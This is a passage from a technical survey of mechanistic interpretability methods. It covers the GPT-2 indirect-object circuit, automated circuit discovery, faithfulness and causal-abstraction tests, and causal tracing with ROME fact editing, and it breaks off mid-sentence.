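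Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. These name-mover heads act at the final "to" and give an average of 59 percent of their attention there to the indirect object. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These negative name-mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong.

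Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) had the largest effect on the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched them, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on heads that act at the second "John" and detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, each at one position:

| Role | Heads | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
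| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
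| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output in an unusual way, as a pointer to where "John" first occurred rather than as a prediction of the next token.

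The S-inhibition heads could steer attention by the subject's identity or by its position. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Random names in the same positions removed the information about identity, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names reversed the information about position, and the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured the subject. Reversing both gave −3.16. The results roughly follow a sum:

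logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 when the identity information is correct, 0 when it comes from unrelated names and −1 when it is reversed. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than twice as much as its identity.

The account, in which the model rejects whichever name is repeated, also predicts that the model will struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that repeats the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The model then wrongly favoured "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

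### Backup heads

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. By the formula in the first section, the name movers have a necessity of 0.05, although path patching had identified them as major direct contributors to the answer.

The researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and labelled eight of the compensating heads backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers even when no heads are removed. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first mention of the subject, and one attends to the second mention. Some of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which lowered the right answer's score less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

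This self-repair can make simple ablation misleading. A head can seem unimportant because other heads compensate for its loss, and a head that normally contributes little can seem important after an ablation. Path patching avoids the first error by holding the other heads at their original outputs. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that self-repair might come from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network.

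### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, the researchers knocked out every attention head outside it and measured the average logit difference. The circuit scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's performance. But the researchers left all the MLPs in place and did not explain what these contribute. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

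Faithfulness alone cannot show that a circuit includes every part the model uses. Suppose that a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing only one would score perfectly. The researchers therefore proposed a test of **completeness**, in which they remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model and compare the results:

incompleteness for K = | L(circuit without K) − L(model without K) |

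In the two-mechanism example, removing the known mechanism leaves the circuit with no way to do the task, while the model still succeeds, so incompleteness is high. A complete circuit should have low incompleteness for every possible K. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a search that added one head at a time to maximize the score. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common.

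**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Removing one head, v, may have little effect if another does the same job, so the test first removes a suitable set K:

minimality of v = | L(circuit without K and v) − L(circuit without K) |

Every head passed, but the standard was low, since the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

A comparison with a simpler 13-head circuit shows the value of the extra tests most clearly. This circuit left out the backup and negative name movers and included only the main heads from the induction and duplicate-token classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it. Removing heads at random or by whole class showed that it was much less complete, although the targeted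 search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

### Automated discovery

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges run from the output of each part to the inputs of later parts. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards its input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a counterfactual prompt. It then measures the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and tests the next one on the reduced graph.

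This requires at least one run over the test prompts for every edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000. On a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the indirect-object task, every head in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues display is among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. But ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, and recovered them only when the threshold was very small. The results also depended on the counterfactual prompts and the choice of metric.

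Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead of measuring each one:

effect of an edge ≈ (counterfactual signal − original signal) · gradient of the metric

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the signal changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, so each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that EAP's circuits resemble ACDC's, but that its linear estimate can miss interactions between components. The estimate can also fail for a single edge. For example, if a head gives nearly all its attention to one word, a slight change in its query has little effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the query entirely might shift the head's attention to another word.

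The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the counterfactual and original inputs. Using more points takes more compute, and recent studies have used between 5 and 30. EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, and the highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on another task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent.

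Edge pruning optimizes over all the edges together. It gives each edge an adjustable gate and trains the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the model's output unchanged. It requires extra memory and changes to the model's code. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that, on a multi-template version of the indirect object task, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than those from the next-best method, at equal faithfulness. The method also ran on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than the models automated methods usually handle.

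### How the ablation changes the score

The original figure of 87 percent came from one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the procedure. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads at particular positions, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, which matches the hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Ablating at every position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered the score. Replacing average activations with activations from single counterfactual sentences also lowered it, although this second drop was statistically clear only for whole heads.

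The circuit's score even depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 in the full model and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Converting first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and averaging the percentages instead gave a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

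Some of these differences arise because the ablations test different claims. Zero ablation also erases the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that supply this information. Mean ablation keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit has no single correct score until researchers specify the ablation and the metric. They compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

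### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An explanation of how a model chooses a name should also account for when it chooses the wrong one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether four circuits do this for GPT-2 small, which preferred the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 test sentences. They ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the sentences the model got right, and counted how often the circuit made the same choice as the model.

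| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness (mean ablation) | Agreement when the model is right (mean ablation) | Agreement when the model is wrong (mean ablation) | Agreement when the model is wrong (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
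| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits usually gave the right answer where the model had given the wrong one. The model's errors make up less than 1 percent of the sentences, so they barely affect an average score. EAP-IG's circuit did best, but it has about 16 times as many edges as ACDC's. Resampling raised error agreement for every circuit but made the circuits less accurate on sentences the model got right. The manual circuit's agreement on those sentences fell to 91.2 percent. With only two possible answers, a circuit that makes more mistakes will match more of the model's mistakes by chance.

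The researchers tested whether errors were hard to reproduce only because they were close decisions, which any disturbance could change. They compared the errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit agreed with 94.9 percent of those correct answers but only 14.8 percent of the errors. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. Errors were not harder to reproduce on a task of completing Python documentation, where an EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced 69.4 percent of another model's errors and 65.6 percent of its correct choices.

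Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the manual circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, and chose 63. On 26,000 new sentences containing 225 errors, this extension raised error agreement from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of the same structure reached 17.3 to 41.3 percent. Adding a fixed bias towards the subject's name reached only 20.4 percent, so the gain did not come from a general tendency to choose the wrong name. However, the extended circuit is far less compact, with 89 head-position pairs instead of 26.

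Most of the 137 recovered errors passed through heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly favours "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object, here "bone", which changes the output of the S-inhibition heads. Inserting only this changed output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the researchers replaced the object information with that from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, the right answer returned in 107 cases. They do not know which property of the object matters. A smaller group of errors involved heads in the first layer that alter how the indirect object's name is represented. Changing the name movers' keys at that position reproduced 35 errors.

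### Choosing between circuits

Automated methods also use faithfulness to decide which circuit to keep. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, except on the year task, where they counted valid completions. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

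The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times each on four tasks. Edge-SP is another method that learns which edges to keep. When they used resampling for both measures, faithfulness misranked 13.2 percent of the pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9 percent from EAP, 20.6 percent from ACDC and 24.4 percent from EAP-IG. On the indirect-object task alone, the rates were 9 percent for Edge-SP, 24 percent for ACDC, and 27 to 28 percent for EAP and EAP-IG. Faithfulness also misranked some pairs that the researchers made without a discovery algorithm, by swapping edges in and out of the manual circuit.

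Most of the losses were small. The median difference in behaviour among the misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points, or about two answers in 300, since the researchers tested each prompt with three different replacements. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 percentage points or more. When two circuits are this close, a score based on whole probability distributions can reasonably disagree with a count of answers. The results cast doubt on small differences in faithfulness score as a reason to prefer one circuit, but they do not suggest that faithfulness is useless for separating good circuits from bad ones.

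Changing the ablation caused more serious disagreements. Geng and colleagues made 30 comparisons between the manual circuit and ACDC's circuits for indirect objects. The faithfulness score favoured the behaviourally worse circuit in all 30 under mean ablation and in none under resampling. The ACDC circuits matched the model's answers 94.7 percent of the time on average, and the manual circuit 99.0 percent.

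Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the altered signals that a circuit receives from the ablated parts around it. They selected 100 misranked pairs in which the difference in behaviour was at least half a percentage point, and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so these results show that the surrounding signals can determine the ranking, but not how often they do so in general. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself.

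Both 2026 studies assess behaviour by running a circuit with the rest of the model altered, so their results also depend on an intervention. In Geng and colleagues' results, the "worse" circuit is the one that performs worse under resampling, so some of the disagreement with mean-ablation scores comes from the difference between the two interventions. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for the manual circuit rises from 15.2 to 40.6 percent when the ablation changes. But their main finding for this task held for all four circuits under all three kinds of ablation they tested. Agreement was always at least 46 percentage points lower on the model's errors than on its correct answers.

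The original account of what the main heads do remains well supported, because it rests on path patching, attention patterns, weights and a successful prediction about repeated names as well as on the circuit's overall score. The recovered errors add to this evidence, since most of them depend on the S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The claim that the 26 heads form a complete explanation has weakened, and Wang and colleagues' own search had already contradicted it.

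The study therefore gives good evidence of causal accuracy for the main heads, but it covers only one sentence pattern and mostly the model's correct answers. The circuit is largely sufficient under the original ablation, provided that all the MLPs remain, but backup heads make it hard to measure whether any one group is necessary. Stability is weak because the faithfulness score changes with the test procedure. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues also found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names. The circuit helped its discoverers write sentences that confuse the model, but none of these studies tested whether it helps anyone else predict or correct the model's behaviour.

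## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

The correct circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small is unknown, so researchers who disagree about it can only compare imperfect scores. Researchers have also built networks whose correct circuits they know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream and assigns each step to a particular attention head or MLP, so anyone who has the program also has the correct circuit. However, a method that works on these networks may fail on one that learned its weights from data, because the compiled weights are mostly zero and every direction has a single meaning.

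InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to implement a given circuit. During training, the researchers copied activations from one input to another and penalised the network when its output differed from what the intended program would give, or when parts outside the circuit affected the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, although people still chose the mechanism. Geng and colleagues ran the intended circuits of ten InterpBench networks with everything else resampled, and the answers matched those of the full networks 97 to 100 percent of the time. Networks with known mechanisms can also be used to find faults in faithfulness scores, as well as in search methods. In one of these networks, when the intended circuit was compared with altered circuits of the same size, the worse-behaving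 circuit had the better score under zero ablation in 72 percent of comparisons.

### Matching interventions

The training rule for InterpBench comes from the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a high-level algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ maps network states to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm.

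Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes B₁, whether the first two inputs are equal, and B₂, whether the last two are equal. It answers yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. A small neural network performs the same task, using two neurons for the first pair of inputs and two more for the second:

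h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the inputs are equal, and one of them is 1 if they differ, so B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together. Later neurons combine the two pairs, and the final output is 0 for yes and positive for no.

An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the algorithm outputs no. Replacing B₁ with its value from the input 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair differs, gives the algorithm two unequal pairs, and its output changes to yes. The matching intervention in the network copies h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first, and the network's output also changes to yes. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and it is 100 percent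 for this alignment.

Suppose the researcher wrongly aligns B₁ with h₁ alone. On 0, 1, 0, 0 the value of h₁ is zero, as it was in the first run, so copying it changes nothing. The network still outputs no, while the algorithm predicts yes. Over all pairs of inputs, the IIA of this alignment is 11/16, or about 69 percent; guessing would give 50 percent.

The alignment is a separate part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under all matching interventions may not establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the theory, constructive abstraction, therefore requires each variable to have a block of the network that no other variable shares.

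In a trained network, a variable may extend over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it among all directions in activation space. It multiplies an activation vector h by a rotation matrix R and reserves the first k entries of the result for the variable. An interchange intervention then builds a new vector from two runs:

h_new = Rᵀ [first k entries of R·h_source, remaining entries of R·h_base]

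The network continues from h_new with its weights unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, and researchers then measure the IIA on held-out pairs of inputs.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations throughout the network with ones from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then checking whether performance stays the same. For example, if h₁ and h₂ matter only because they show whether the first two inputs are equal, then replacing their values on 0, 1 with their values on 1, 0 should make no difference. A hypothesis under which no two inputs are equivalent permits no replacements and passes automatically, so a pass is informative only if the hypothesis implies that the network ignores some information.

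### A benchmark on ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on language models that nobody designed for the purpose. It uses GPT-2 small and three newer models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on a private test set.

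One track tests how well a method finds circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections upwards, and the benchmark plots their normalised faithfulness F against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. It is higher when the circuits perform the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, so it grows when F is either above or below 1. If F were 0.5 for every circuit with less than half the connections and 1.5 for every larger one, the CPR would be 1, as it would for a perfect match, but the CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

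These scores cannot show whether a circuit is correct, because nobody knows the correct circuits in these models. Researchers also cannot count a circuit's correct and missing connections, or work out the best score any method could reach. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a network, trained as in InterpBench, that performs the indirect-object task with a known circuit. For this network, they report how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, where chance would give 0.5.

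| Method | Ranking of the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect objects (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5, indirect objects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

One version of EAP-IG averages gradients over the input embeddings, and the other over the activations inside the model. The inputs version did best on average across all tasks. Exact patching had the lowest distance on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance at ranking the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

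The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can locate a variable of a proposed algorithm. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. The algorithm carries in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher copies the supposed carry features from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The track also includes questions about a city's country, continent and language. Like most scores for the indirect-object circuit, these scores cover only prompts that the model answers correctly, because Mueller and colleagues exclude the rest.

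*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on both tracks. For circuits, combining the scores of four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG (inputs). Another entry discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. It achieved some of the lowest distances, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG (inputs). Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

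For variables, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. The IIA results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, are as follows:

| Where the method looks for the variable | Position of the right answer | City's continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 53% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| Individual entries of the vector | 66% | 68% | 47% |
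| DAS | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| DAS with a small added network | 81% | 83% | not tested |
| DAS with one simple non-linear function | not tested | 84% | 53% |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its features did no better here than the vector's own entries. DAS has an advantage over both because it learns its directions using the proposed algorithm, while the others only select from existing candidates.

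The scores for the carry may be low because the model adds without computing a carry, or because it represents the carry in a form that rotations cannot isolate. More flexible methods could in principle distinguish these cases, but Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may construct the variable instead of finding it in the model.

### One XOR network, many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They called such an explanation identifiable, a term statisticians use for a quantity that the data determine uniquely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit in it.

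They first searched for circuits by deleting each combination of neurons and connections in turn, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with the rest of its circuit, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The number is so large partly because a reading depends on the threshold above which the researcher counts a value as 1. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5.

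Starting instead from algorithms, they chose two candidate ways of computing XOR and searched for mappings from each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100 percent. They found 159, not counting any that a broader mapping already contained. Both algorithms had perfect mappings in the same network, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

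As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

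These tests are easier to pass than those for a language model, since XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise. But the problem also occurs beyond logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that even a fixed algorithm and a fixed network can have several valid alignments. The dispute over S₅ is a practical example of the first difficulty, since rival accounts of one network passed similar intervention tests.

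### Alignments that fit almost anything

The mappings in the XOR study were simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as the researcher likes. DAS restricts the map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Without the restriction, they proved, any network that performs a task correctly can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

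- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second assumption matters most. If every activation vector identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

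The researchers also trained such maps. Their algorithm for indirect objects has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They aligned this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using a flexible but invertible neural network as the map. The IIA was 100 percent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a version of the equality task above, rotations found the variables easily in the early layers of a small network but poorly in the third layer. This difference had seemed to show where the network computes equality, but it disappeared with non-linear maps.

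One reply is to keep the maps linear, which avoids the theorem. But the test then depends on the assumption that networks represent information linearly, and researchers have found some concepts that do not appear to follow this pattern. Another reply, which Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Such a map may overfit so severely that nobody could learn it from limited data or apply it to new inputs. However, the maps they trained on random models also succeeded on held-out examples, which weakens this reply.

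A more promising reply is to measure how complex a map has to be. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, but a linear map was nearly perfect only after training ended. The required complexity therefore adds information to the score, although Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

Philosophers once proposed that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping connects its states to those of the computation. Critics replied that this made it too easy for a system to qualify. Geiger and colleagues discuss the choice of acceptable mappings as a modern version of that problem, and argue that it is best approached through generalisation and prediction.

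### Untrained networks as a control

Networks with random weights are a useful general check on interpretability methods. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, so signals in some brain regions seemed to predict the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because probes, saliency maps, circuit searches and causal alignments can all give plausible results on untrained networks.

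The proposed remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, or null hypothesis. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to a set of randomised ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can reach the usual 0.05 threshold without much computation. In one experiment, probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's result differed significantly from those for 100 randomised copies. A random layer still passes on much of the information about which words are in the text, and that may be enough for the probe. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers of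 the trained model beat the randomised copies.

The meaning of a result depends on the alternative it is compared with. A second experiment, on the latitude and longitude of places, randomised a Pythia model's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, which fell to 38 percent after the random layers. The trained model's final layers explained significantly more. This comparison separates what the later layers contribute from what the embeddings already contain. Other possible controls include randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, and using a partly trained copy of the model.

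Comparison with randomised networks would not reduce the 85 circuits in the XOR study to one, because that network had learned the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate problem and illustrates it with a model in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input. The model outputs 1 if either part is 1. As in the earlier two-mechanism example, either part alone passes as a circuit, and preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them because they are the same size. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit containing only B, because the model then outputs 1 while that circuit outputs 0. Only the circuit with both parts passes every test of this kind. Adding tests can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large model researchers may not know which tests would separate the candidates.

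The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which behaviour and interventions they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. They should also report how the result varies across prompts, seeds and settings. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. On a pragmatic view, two explanations of a network can likewise coexist if each helps people predict or control it. Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm cannot accept this and needs evidence that rules out the competing explanations.

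The two-part model suggests that the disagreement matters in practice when the goal is to stop the behaviour. Either A or B is enough to predict the model's normal output, but stopping the behaviour requires knowing about both, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Explanation is still possible when more than one algorithm passes the test, but passing is then weaker evidence that the network uses that particular algorithm. A defensible claim has to specify the permitted maps, the inputs, the interventions and the purpose, so that others can look for an intervention on which a rival explanation would predict something different.

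Networks with known mechanisms give the most direct evidence about causal accuracy, because researchers can compare a method's answer with the intended circuit. Researchers can also check whether sufficiency scores favour the right circuit, and the XOR study shows that many different circuits can be sufficient at once. Evidence on stability is mostly negative, since rankings of methods change with the task and the score. The studies cover only small artificial networks and a few short tasks in ordinary models. None of them measured whether explanations that pass these tests help people understand or repair a model.

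## Recalling and editing facts in GPT models

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer comes from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. If researchers knew which weights to change, they might correct one outdated fact without retraining the model. Work on GPT models supports this idea much better than it supports the idea that a successful correction shows where the model stores the fact.

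### Tracing a fact through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about which landmark the prompt concerns. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores a single activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. The model then recomputes everything that depends on that activation as usual.

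effect of an activation = P(right answer, noisy run with restoration) − P(right answer, noisy run)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that raised it to 0.47 would recover about half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations at the last token of the prompt in the final layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. An unexpected second peak appeared in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that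 token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations while fixing the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, so those layers had been acting through the MLPs above them. Fixing the attention outputs made much less difference. They proposed that the middle MLPs take the subject as input and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

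### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues tested this account by changing the weights. They treated an MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory in which the neurons' activations for a subject are a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, they changed W so that it returns a new value for the Space Needle's key while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

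The key k\* is the average of the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings. For the value v\*, an optimiser searches for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for altering how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The edit, called Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, is then a single calculation:

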